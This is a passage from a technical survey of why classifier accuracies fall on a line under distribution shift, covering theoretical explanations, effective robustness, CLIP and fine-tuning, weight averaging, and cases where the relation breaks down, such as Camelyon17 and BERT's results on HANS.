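This is the best evidence for the Gaussian model, because it tested the theory's prediction on real networks, where the prediction could have failed. But it is a single experiment on one dataset. The R-squared of 0.93 is also well below the 0.99 for fog on the same dataset, so covariance is probably not the whole explanation.

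### Models that fail on the same examples

In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) derive an approximate line from two conditions, without assuming that the data follow any particular distribution. First, a better model must rarely fail on an example that a worse one gets right. Second, the shift must not change too much how often each combination of the models' right and wrong answers occurs.

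Suppose three hypothetical models, D, E and F, have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. They are perfectly ordered, so E is right on every example D gets right, and F is right on every example E gets right.

| Models that are right | Share of ID examples | Share of OOD examples |
|---|---|---|
| D, E and F | 60% | 50% |
| E and F only | 10% | 12% |
| F only | 10% | 9% |
| None | 20% | 29% |

The OOD accuracies are 50%, 62% and 71%. A straight line through D and F passes through 60.5% at E's ID accuracy, so E is just 1.5 points above it. The large change in the top row doesn't affect this distance, because it lowers all three accuracies equally. Only the two middle rows do, and if both had grown by the same proportion, the points would lie exactly on a line.

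In general, let g and h be the gaps in ID accuracy between neighbouring models. If the models stay ordered and neither middle row changes by more than a fraction δ, the middle model is at most 2δgh/(g + h) from the line. With gaps of 10 points and δ = 0.2, this bound is 2 points.

Neither condition is enough by itself. If the shares in the middle rows became 40% and 0%, the models would still be ordered, but their OOD accuracies would be 50%, 90% and 90%, which would put E 20 points above the line. Mania and Sra construct three models with the same ID accuracies that make their mistakes independently. A shift no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 can put the middle one 16.3 points off the line, whereas the limit for ordered models would be 5.5 points.

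They checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet classifiers. If a model with 60% accuracy and one with 70% made independent mistakes, the worse model would be right and the better one wrong on 18% of images. Among the real classifiers, this happened on fewer than 9% of images for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for 76% of pairs. Each combination of right and wrong answers became at most 38% more common or 31% less common on ImageNetV2, apart from a margin of less than one percentage point.

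With these values, if a worse model beats a better one on at most 5% of images, three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% must lie within 4.2 points of some line. The 66 classifiers were closer than that, all within one point of the fitted line on the probit scale. The theory therefore explains why the accuracies fall roughly on a line, but not why they fit it so closely. Mania and Sra suggest that the excellent probit fit may be partly luck, since two straight segments in plain percentages fit almost as well (R-squared of 0.997 against 0.998).

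The theory explains CIFAR-10.1 less well. Some rare combinations of answers became more than twice as common there, so the theory's guarantee is weak, yet the line is one of the tightest known. The two conditions are enough to produce a line, but evidently a line can also appear when they are only partly met.

### Why are models so alike?

Mania and Sra leave open why better models get nearly everything right that worse ones do. The cause could be shared training data, similar designs or something else. Measuring how often models agree isn't enough to identify it, because accurate models often agree even by chance. As *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) notes, two models with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes still agree on at least 81% of examples.

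*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) compared the mistakes of small image networks of different sizes. Of the images that either the smallest or the largest network in one family got wrong, 35% were missed by both. If the larger network had failed only where the smaller one did, the figure would have been about 42%. This means about one in eight of the larger network's mistakes were on images that the smaller one got right, so the ordering is imperfect but strong. The paper also found that networks of similar size but different designs made more similar mistakes than networks of the same design but different sizes, which fits the idea of a common scale of skill.

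Design still has some influence on which errors models make, at least in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size.

### Lines in overparameterised regression

A third kind of theory calculates the errors of simple models exactly. In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) study networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the output layer, which predicts a number instead of a class. They consider a pure covariate shift with Gaussian inputs whose covariance differs between training and test.

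Let m be the number of training examples and n the number of random features. Tripuraneni and colleagues let m, n and the dimension of the inputs grow large in fixed proportion, which makes the average error predictable. They then consider overparameterised models, which have more features than training examples, with no penalty on the weights. In that case their formulas reduce to

ID error = A + B × m/(n − m)

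OOD error = A′ + B′ × m/(n − m),

where A, B, A′ and B′ do not depend on n. The term m/(n − m) reflects how much the predictions depend on chance, such as which random features the network happens to have. With 1,000 examples, it falls from 1 to 0.1 as the number of features rises from 2,000 to 11,000. Both errors depend on n only through this term, so they lie on an exact straight line with slope B′/B.

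The theory also bounds the slope, depending on whether the shift is hard or easy. If the inputs keep the same overall scale, a shift is hard when it moves their variation towards directions in which the training inputs varied little. The slope is then at least 1, so a model that improves on the training distribution improves at least as much on the new one. If the shift instead moves variation towards directions in which the training inputs varied a lot, it is easy and the slope is at most 1.

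Tripuraneni and colleagues compare this with ImageNet classifiers, whose accuracies had a slope above 1 on greyscale images and below 1 on images that annotators easily agreed on. The comparison is weak support, because a fixed loss or gain in probits would produce the same pattern in models that are more than 50% accurate.

The exact linear relation also covers fewer cases than accuracy on the line. It concerns squared error, and it relates models that differ only in their number of features. The relation is clearly curved when there are fewer features than examples, though it stays nearly straight with a small ridge penalty.

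*Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* (LeJeune, Liu and Heckel, 2022) extends the approach to classification and to models that differ in their ridge penalty or amount of training data. In general, the two errors of a linear model can depend on as many as six quantities. The errors rise and fall together only if the assumptions reduce these to one.

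In the simplest case, ridge regression recovers the true weights multiplied by a number *a* between 0 and 1, and a stronger penalty lowers *a*. The squared error on each distribution is then a constant plus a multiple of (1 − *a*)², so changing the penalty moves a model's two errors along a straight line. For classification errors, the proven result is only that the two rise together under covariate shift, although for some shifts the relationship is linear once the errors are transformed, much as on the probit scale. Different families of models can follow different curves.

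LeJeune and colleagues conclude that the lines arise in regression because the inputs on the two distributions occupy different but overlapping sets of directions, and in classification because the scale of the features changes. If so, we can't tell from a line alone which mechanism produced it.

### Can theory say in advance which shifts will show a line?

Miller and colleagues say that neither their own model nor those of Recht and colleagues can yet predict where lines will occur in real data. Their theorem requires values of α, β and γ, and nobody knows how to measure these for a shift between two sets of photographs. It also assumes that α is positive. If a shift reversed the signal that models rely on, α would be negative and the line would slope downward.

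Mania and Sra's conditions are measurable, but checking the one about the shift requires knowing which labelled OOD examples each model gets right, and anyone who knows that can plot the accuracies directly. The condition about the models can be checked with ID data alone, so a failure there would at least give early warning that the accuracies may not fall on a line.

Covariances are more promising because they can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Deep networks transform the pixels before classifying them, so it is less clear which covariance to compare, and the choice can matter. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) predicts the OOD performance of linear classifiers trained on a network's internal features, using a similarity measure that accounts for covariance. Performance was almost linear in that measure, with an R-squared of 0.98, but using a different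 covariance lowered the R-squared to 0.83.

Other recent theory makes exact calculations possible in more cases but doesn't settle the question. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) applied random-feature models to disagreement between models. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives formulas for the error under covariate shift at each stage of training, which could show whether partly trained models should stay on a line. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that a theory of this kind must make assumptions about how the two distributions are related, and that it should state them.

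The theories are more informative about which models could leave an existing line. In the Gaussian model, a classifier must have learned something about the direction of the shift to leave the line. In Mania and Sra's account, it must classify different examples correctly than earlier models did, or succeed on examples that the shift makes much more common. They guessed that CLIP was such a model. It had just appeared and was unusually accurate on ImageNetV2 for its ImageNet score.

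## What lifts a model above the line?

A method may raise a model's OOD accuracy simply by making the model better at the task. If ID accuracy rose too, the line already predicts some improvement on the shifted data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with two models, here called G and H. G is right on 80% of the original test set and 75% of the shifted one, while H is right on 90% and 76%. H's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, compared with five for G.

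### Effective and relative robustness

To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues fit a baseline to models that had ordinary training. Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the baseline predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

They fit the baseline on the logit scale, where an accuracy a becomes ln(a/(1 − a)). Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the values of such a fit for ImageNet and ImageNetV2:

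logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ID accuracy) − 0.4896.

This line predicts an OOD accuracy of 68.8% for G and 82.3% for H. If their scores came from these two test sets, G would be 6.2 points above the line and H 6.3 points below it.

Effective robustness alone doesn't make a method worth using. A method that lowers ID accuracy a lot and OOD accuracy a little also moves a model above the line, much as the algorithms designed for distribution shift did on tabular data. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that the method causes. If f′ is the model with the method and f is the same model without it, then

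τ(f′) = OOD accuracy of f′ − OOD accuracy of f.

A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive.

### Most robustness methods leave models near the line

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 with standard training, 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. The robustness techniques were mainly special data augmentation, changes to the network, and adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples.

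On most natural shifts, the 86 models were no better than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. Many resisted synthetic shifts, but this rarely improved their performance on natural ones. Among the models without standard training, the correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and effective robustness to image corruptions was only 0.24. For adversarial attacks, it was −0.05. A benchmark such as ImageNet-C is therefore a poor substitute for testing on new photographs, although some individual corruptions, such as blur and brightness, were more informative than average.

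Adversarial training shows why relative robustness matters. Two of the test sets use short video clips to compare a model's accuracy on one frame with its accuracy on the worst of the neighbouring frames, which look almost the same to a person. Adversarially trained models had average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s had average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points, so on average they were less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

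ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and cartoons, is an exception to the general result. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and had a positive relative robustness of 5.7. A method that helps on one natural test set may therefore not help on another with a different kind of shift.

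Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached 1.5, and one trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million images, reached 1.1. The JFT-300M network lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. Another network trained on JFT-300M had an effective robustness of −0.23.

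So the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random samples of ImageNet, ranging from 1/2 to 1/32 of the images, and on subsets of its classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier.

### Zero-shot CLIP

CLIP was the first model to rise far above the line on many natural shifts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and tested it zero-shot on ImageNet and seven natural shifts. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with captions such as "a photo of a banana", one for each class, and picks the closest match. The zero-shot models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

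The best version of CLIP scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-101. The line above predicts that a model with that score will get 64.2% on ImageNetV2. CLIP got 70.1%, so its effective robustness is 5.9 points. That is nearly three times the largest gain from extra data that Taori and colleagues singled out among the most accurate models.

CLIP's advantage has limits. *Learning Transferable Visual Models* reports that CLIP reaches only 88% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits, less than a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. A search of CLIP's training data found almost no images resembling those digits. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds that CLIP is more robust than standard models mainly under natural shifts, and generally no more robust under the other kinds of shift tested.

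### Which part of CLIP's training matters?

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in five ways. Its training set contains 400 million images and draws on a different mix of sources. It learns from captions instead of class labels, and it uses text again at test time. Its contrastive loss trains the network to give an image and its own caption similar representations, and to give mismatched images and captions different ones. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined these differences one at a time as possible causes of CLIP's robustness.

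"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" rules out the number of training images as the source of CLIP's robustness, based on the earlier sampling experiments. To test captions, the researchers needed a dataset with both captions and class labels for the same pictures. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them and called the result ImageNet-Captions. They trained one network on these images with the captions, using CLIP's method, and a matching network with the class labels. On most of the shifts, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's trained CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

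The caption-trained models were weak, with at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet without further help, so the experiment could have missed a benefit of language that appears only in stronger models. Fang and colleagues therefore ran the opposite experiment, which kept varied images and removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images, because CLIP models trained on it lie above the ImageNet line. They first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that gives two altered copies of an image similar representations. They then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

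| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class labels found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, even though one of them never used a language model. Captions still helped supply the labels, but any other source of labels for those pictures could have been used instead.

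Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred experiments with one trained CLIP model, varying the captions and class names used at test time. Some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. They got the same effect by mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses. Random guessing is equally accurate on both test sets, so mixing it in moves any model towards the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal, and can lift it above the line while making it less accurate.

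The contrastive loss was the remaining possible cause. Several networks trained on ImageNet images with contrastive or related methods, including SimCLRv2 and SwAV, had little or no effective robustness. That left the mix of training images as the main cause. Captions matter indirectly, because they let developers train on varied web images without paying anyone to label them.

Other evidence supports this conclusion. Andreassen and colleagues used a BiT network, trained on JFT's class labels without captions, as a zero-shot classifier by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. It had about as much effective robustness as CLIP, although its ImageNet accuracy was about five points lower. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) finds that zero-shot CLIP models are robust when trained on web collections such as LAION, but not when trained on ImageNet-Captions.

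*Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) disputes the claim that language contributes so little. It cites work in which models trained with captions outperformed SimCLR, provided the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent. But that comparison measured how well models transfer to new tasks, and a model can transfer better without lying further above the line, so the two findings are compatible.

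In terms of the Gaussian model, a network trained on many sketches from the web has learned something about the direction of a shift to sketches, which could explain why it leaves the line.

### Robust models get different images right

Mania and Sra explained the line by assuming that better models rarely fail on images that worse ones get right. They suspected that CLIP broke this pattern, and Andreassen and colleagues confirmed it. When they paired zero-shot CLIP with a standard model, the better of the two failed on images the worse one got right much more often than in pairs of standard models. The same was true of a BiT network pretrained on JFT and stopped partway through fine-tuning, when its effective robustness was highest.

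All the standard models in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% or so of ImageNet's test images. The BiT network got 10% of these right, and CLIP about 8%. The 237 images that BiT got right covered 198 classes, and the researchers saw no pattern when they looked through them. Varied pretraining seems to give a model a somewhat different ordering of images from easy to hard than the one standard models share.

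### Fine-tuning brings models back to the line

Fine-tuning raises CLIP's ID accuracy but removes most of its effective robustness. The CLIP paper fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training set and left the rest of the network unchanged. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy over the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy improved clearly only on ImageNetV2, the closest copy of ImageNet, and fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet.

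Even a little task data has some of this effect. A classifier fitted to 16 examples per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. Its robustness advantage over standard models shrank as the number of examples grew.

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data. When they fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, it rose, peaked and then gradually declined. By the end of training it had vanished on ImageNetV2, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks trained from random weights never had a significant amount. The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger and more varied pretraining sets.

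The fine-tuned models' effective robustness fell even though their ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising, because OOD accuracy was rising more slowly than the line predicts.

Forgetting what was learned in pretraining doesn't seem to explain why fine-tuning reduces effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, the network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet but lost just as much effective robustness. Keeping the original output classes and changing the order of easy and hard examples didn't reduce the loss either.

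### How fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) propose a mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They treat a network as a feature extractor followed by a final layer, the head, which turns the features into an answer. Linear probing, which was used in the CLIP paper, trains only the head. Full fine-tuning also changes the extractor, but only in directions that occur in the training data.

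In an invented example of this consequence, each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained extractor computes x₁ + x₂, which is ideal, and the head multiplies this sum by a number c. In the training data, x₂ is always zero.

Linear probing finds c = 2, which gives the right output for every input, including those with a nonzero x₂. Full fine-tuning adjusts both c and the extractor's weight on x₁. If c starts at zero and the training steps are very small, fine-tuning ends with c ≈ 1.25 and a weight of about 1.6 on x₁. Their product is 2, so the training error is zero. But the weight on x₂ is still 1, because x₂ is zero in every training example. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

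The damage occurs because the extractor changes while the head is still wrong. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest linear probing before full fine-tuning. In the example, c would already be 2 when fine-tuning begins, so fine-tuning would change nothing. They compared the three procedures on ten shifts, using networks with several kinds of pretraining, including CLIP.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy | CIFAR-10.1 | STL-10 |
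|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 92.3% | 82.4% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 93.5% | 90.7% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely copy the original test sets. This fits the theory, since their images vary in much the same directions as the training data. Full fine-tuning also did better with a weaker pretrained network, whose features were less worth preserving.

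Measurements of the features give the theory mixed support. The theory predicts that fine-tuning changes the features of ID images more than those of OOD images, but on one dataset the difference was only about 13%. The combined method changed both about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did, which is stronger evidence that a good starting head protects the features.

Linear probing was not safer in every later study. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning strategies on each of six kinds of image. Linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, at 73%. This is consistent with the theory if the pretrained features don't suit the new images well enough to be worth keeping. In the same experiments, models fine-tuned on ordinary photographs, which were closest to the pretraining data, had lower OOD robustness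 than models fine-tuned on infographics or quick drawings.

The loss also occurs outside classification. *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI* (2023) trained a model to reconstruct medical scans using a varied collection, then fine-tuned it separately on each of four new datasets. Each time, the model improved on that dataset but got worse on all the others. In the camera-trap study by Jeon and colleagues, plain fine-tuning made the model worse even on the same cameras.

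### Averaging the weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to keep much of the benefit of both models. They fine-tune CLIP as usual, then average each weight in the fine-tuned network with the same weight in the original. If θ₀ stands for the zero-shot weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

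where α is a number between 0 and 1. They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The method, WiSE-FT, needs no extra training, and the result runs as fast as a single network.

The table gives their results for the largest CLIP model. The last column is effective robustness on ImageNetV2, in points, calculated from the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted.

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts | Effective robustness |
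|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% | 88.9% | 77.2% | 73.3% | 5.9 |
| Linear classifier on ImageNet | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 76.1% | 72.6% | 0.3 |
| Fully fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 65.4% | 68.6% | −0.1 |
| Average of zero-shot and fully fine-tuned | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.8 |

Averaging raised accuracy under shift by 8.3 points over the fine-tuned model and 3.6 points over the zero-shot one. It also slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet. However, it recovered less than a third of the effective robustness on ImageNetV2 that fine-tuning had removed. The two results differ because the averaged model has much higher ImageNet accuracy than zero-shot CLIP, so the line predicts higher accuracy under shift for it.

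The fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high all along the straight path between their weights. By contrast, averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random weights usually gives a network no better than guessing. The zero-shot and fine-tuned networks also make different mistakes. When only the last layer changes, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs, and the zero-shot model is more confident on most of the shifted data, so its output tends to decide the prediction where it is more reliable.

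On six more test sets, including satellite images, camera traps and video frames, the method raised OOD accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered accuracy on the original distribution by at most 0.3 points. It produced similar gains with ALIGN and BASIC, two other models trained on captioned images.

ID accuracy is a poor guide to which fine-tuned model to keep. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model with two learning rates and got ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. This is another example of underspecification, here among models that started from the same weights. Weight averaging removed much of the sensitivity to the learning rate.

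### Which test set counts as in-distribution?

Effective robustness depends on which test set is on the horizontal axis, and for zero-shot CLIP there is no obvious choice.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, show that the choice of in-distribution test set can reverse which models are above the line. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, most of the YFCC models were above the ImageNet models' line. When they used accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures instead of ImageNet accuracy, most of the ImageNet models were above the YFCC models' line.

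A model does worse on a test set that doesn't match its training data. When its accuracy on that set is low, the OOD accuracy predicted from the line is also low and easy to exceed. Part of CLIP's effective robustness could therefore arise because its training data doesn't match ImageNet, which lowers its ImageNet accuracy.

Shi and colleagues propose using both test sets at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on them, the baseline becomes

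logit(OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b,

which is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still the difference between the actual and predicted OOD accuracy. They tested this first on 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or mixtures of the two. With CIFAR-10 accuracy alone as the baseline, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.91 points on CIFAR-10.2. With both accuracies it was 0.56, and the typical prediction error for all 148 models fell from 2.22 points to 0.95. The apparent gains of CLIP-like models also diminished under this measure.

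Adding a second predictor never worsens the fit to the existing models, but one extra number would be unlikely to halve the error across 148 models by chance. A harder problem is that if varied web data improves both the web test score and the OOD score, controlling for the web score removes some of the benefit that a developer wants. Zero-shot CLIP is more accurate on ImageNetV2 than a standard classifier with the same ImageNet score. Shi and colleagues' result suggests that this advantage comes from competence on another distribution rather than a general ability to withstand change. Fang and colleagues likewise trace the advantage to the training images.

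*LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) tries to put both families of model on one line while keeping ImageNet as the only ID test set. It replaces accuracy with a measure of how bad a model's mistakes are, based on the lowest common ancestor (LCA) of the correct class and the model's answer. This is the most specific category that contains both in a hierarchy of classes. Mistaking one breed of terrier for another is therefore a smaller error than mistaking a terrier for a lighthouse. Across 75 models, including ordinary classifiers and models trained on captions, LCA distance on ImageNet had a strong linear relationship with accuracy on five shifted test sets. A model whose mistakes are close to the right answer has probably learned features of the object itself, which are more likely to remain useful when the style or background changes.

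### Has CLIP already seen the test images?

Training images collected from the web may include copies of the test images, or pictures very like them. The CLIP paper looked for duplicates in 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. Removing the duplicates from the test sets rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But the researchers could not check how many duplicates their detector had missed among the 400 million training images, and pictures can be very similar without being copies.

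*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) measured similarity with CLIP's own image representations. In ImageNet-Sketch, 3.1% of the images had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. The accuracy of a CLIP model trained on LAION rose with similarity, from about 35% on sketches with no close match in its training data to up to 69% on those with a near-copy.

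This correlation doesn't prove that the close matches cause the high accuracy, because sketches of common objects may be both easier to classify and more frequent online. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the ImageNet training picture most similar to each test image, deleted every LAION picture that was more similar than that, and retrained CLIP on the rest. The remaining pictures were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's are. CLIP lost some accuracy on certain benchmarks, but its overall performance stayed high.

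The same group's later experiment, described with the benchmarks, removed renditions of every kind from the training data, which cut CLIP's accuracy on renditions by more than half. Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP needs to have seen many sketches of some kind, but not a close match for each test sketch.

### Ratio or difference?

Some researchers define "effective robustness" differently, as OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. A model can improve under one definition and get worse under the other. Suppose training raises a model's ID accuracy from 80% to 90% and its OOD accuracy from 40% to 48%. The ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.53. But if the line predicts 40% OOD accuracy before training and 52% after, the model starts on the line and ends four points below it.

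*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) gives a real example. It studies small vision transformers that learn to copy a pretrained network's attention maps, which record what parts of an image the network draws on. Across training runs of different lengths, the ratio rose with training time, with a correlation of 0.978. But robustness measured as distance from a fitted line fell with training time, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on the choice of baseline models.

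The choice of measure also changed the comparison between training methods. Fully fine-tuned networks were more robust than the copying networks for all three random seeds when measured by the ratio, but less robust for two of the three when measured by distance from the line. Ponnock added this check after the main analysis, and the 24 models available for the baseline had ID accuracies only between about 82% and 89%, which is a narrow range for fitting a line. The disagreement is still a reason for caution when comparing papers that use the same name for both measures.

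The two definitions agree when models have equal ID accuracy, because both then rank them by OOD accuracy. Ponnock saved the networks throughout training and so could compare fine-tuned and copying networks at matched accuracy. At the highest accuracy levels both reached, their ratios differed by less than 0.01.

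## When does the relation weaken or reverse?

Suppose that a classifier can identify an animal from two cues. The object cue is the animal's own shape, and it gives the right answer for 80% of images on both distributions. The background cue is right for 90% of ID images but only 30% of OOD images. If a model follows the background on a share b of the images, picked at random, and the object on the rest, its accuracies in per cent are

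ID accuracy = 80 + 10b

OOD accuracy = 80 − 50b.

Across models that differ only in b, ID and OOD accuracy are negatively correlated. These models lie on an inverse line, where OOD accuracy falls five points for each point gained in ID accuracy. But models can also differ in how well they detect the object cue, as in the last three rows of the table.

| Images judged by background | Accuracy of the object cue | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
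|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 80% | 85% | 55% |
| All | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Half | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Half | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Half | 90% | 90% | 60% |

The last three models lie on a rising line, 30 points below the diagonal, although the shift is the same. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on how the models differ as well as on the shift. If they differ in both the accuracy of the object cue and the share of images judged by background, the larger source of variation determines the sign. Near the second row, the correlation vanishes when the standard deviation is about 4.5 points for object-cue accuracy and 10 points for the share judged by background. With more variation in object-cue accuracy, the correlation becomes positive.

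The pattern also depends on how accurate the object cue is. If it were right 90% of the time, ID accuracy would stay at 90% as models shifted from the object to the background, while OOD accuracy would fall from 90% to 30%, making the line vertical. If it were right 95% of the time, the same shift would lower both accuracies, and the line would slope upward again. In this example, the line slopes downward only when the spurious feature predicts the ID labels better than the reliable one does, in which case ERM favours the spurious feature.

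### Camelyon17

Camelyon17, the tumour-detection dataset with slides from five hospitals, is the clearest example of a natural shift without a linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained models on it, and those with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50%, or chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so random variation between runs doesn't fully explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

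The random seed still matters a great deal. Koh and colleagues trained one network ten times, changing only the seed. Its ID accuracy was consistent, but its accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some runs did well everywhere, but they could not be reliably identified from the training data or the validation data, which included another unseen hospital. Koh and colleagues therefore ask researchers to submit results from ten seeds for this dataset instead of the usual three.

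Stain colour is a likely cause. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) finds that patches with and without tumours at the three training hospitals differ enough in average colour for a model to predict the label from a simple colour threshold. A new hospital stains its slides differently, so models that rely on colour may fail there while models that rely on the cells do better. The cells' appearance also varies between hospitals, because hospitals see different mixes of cancer stages.

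Miller and colleagues suggest that the similarity of patches from the same slide or hospital may add to the scatter on Camelyon17. A model that gets one patch wrong will tend to get similar patches wrong too, so differences between models don't average out. They imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling a dataset with altered copies of a few images. OOD accuracy then varied more, and the effect was much larger for the test set than for the training set. Some of the scatter may therefore come from the test set having fewer independent examples than patches.

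### One language model, a hundred seeds

Random seeds can have an even larger effect on language tasks. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's pretrained language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. The runs all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

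The 100 models performed almost identically on held-out MNLI pairs. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. On pairs where this assumption is wrong, guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the models ranged from 5% to 55%. On those that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", they ranged from 0% to 66%.

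Accuracy was reasonably consistent across models in the other five of HANS's six main categories. The models therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned one shortcut, and their MNLI scores did not indicate which ones had.

The successful and unsuccessful runs seem to have reached distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models, which found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the training loss, which are regions of weights with low error separated by weights with higher error.

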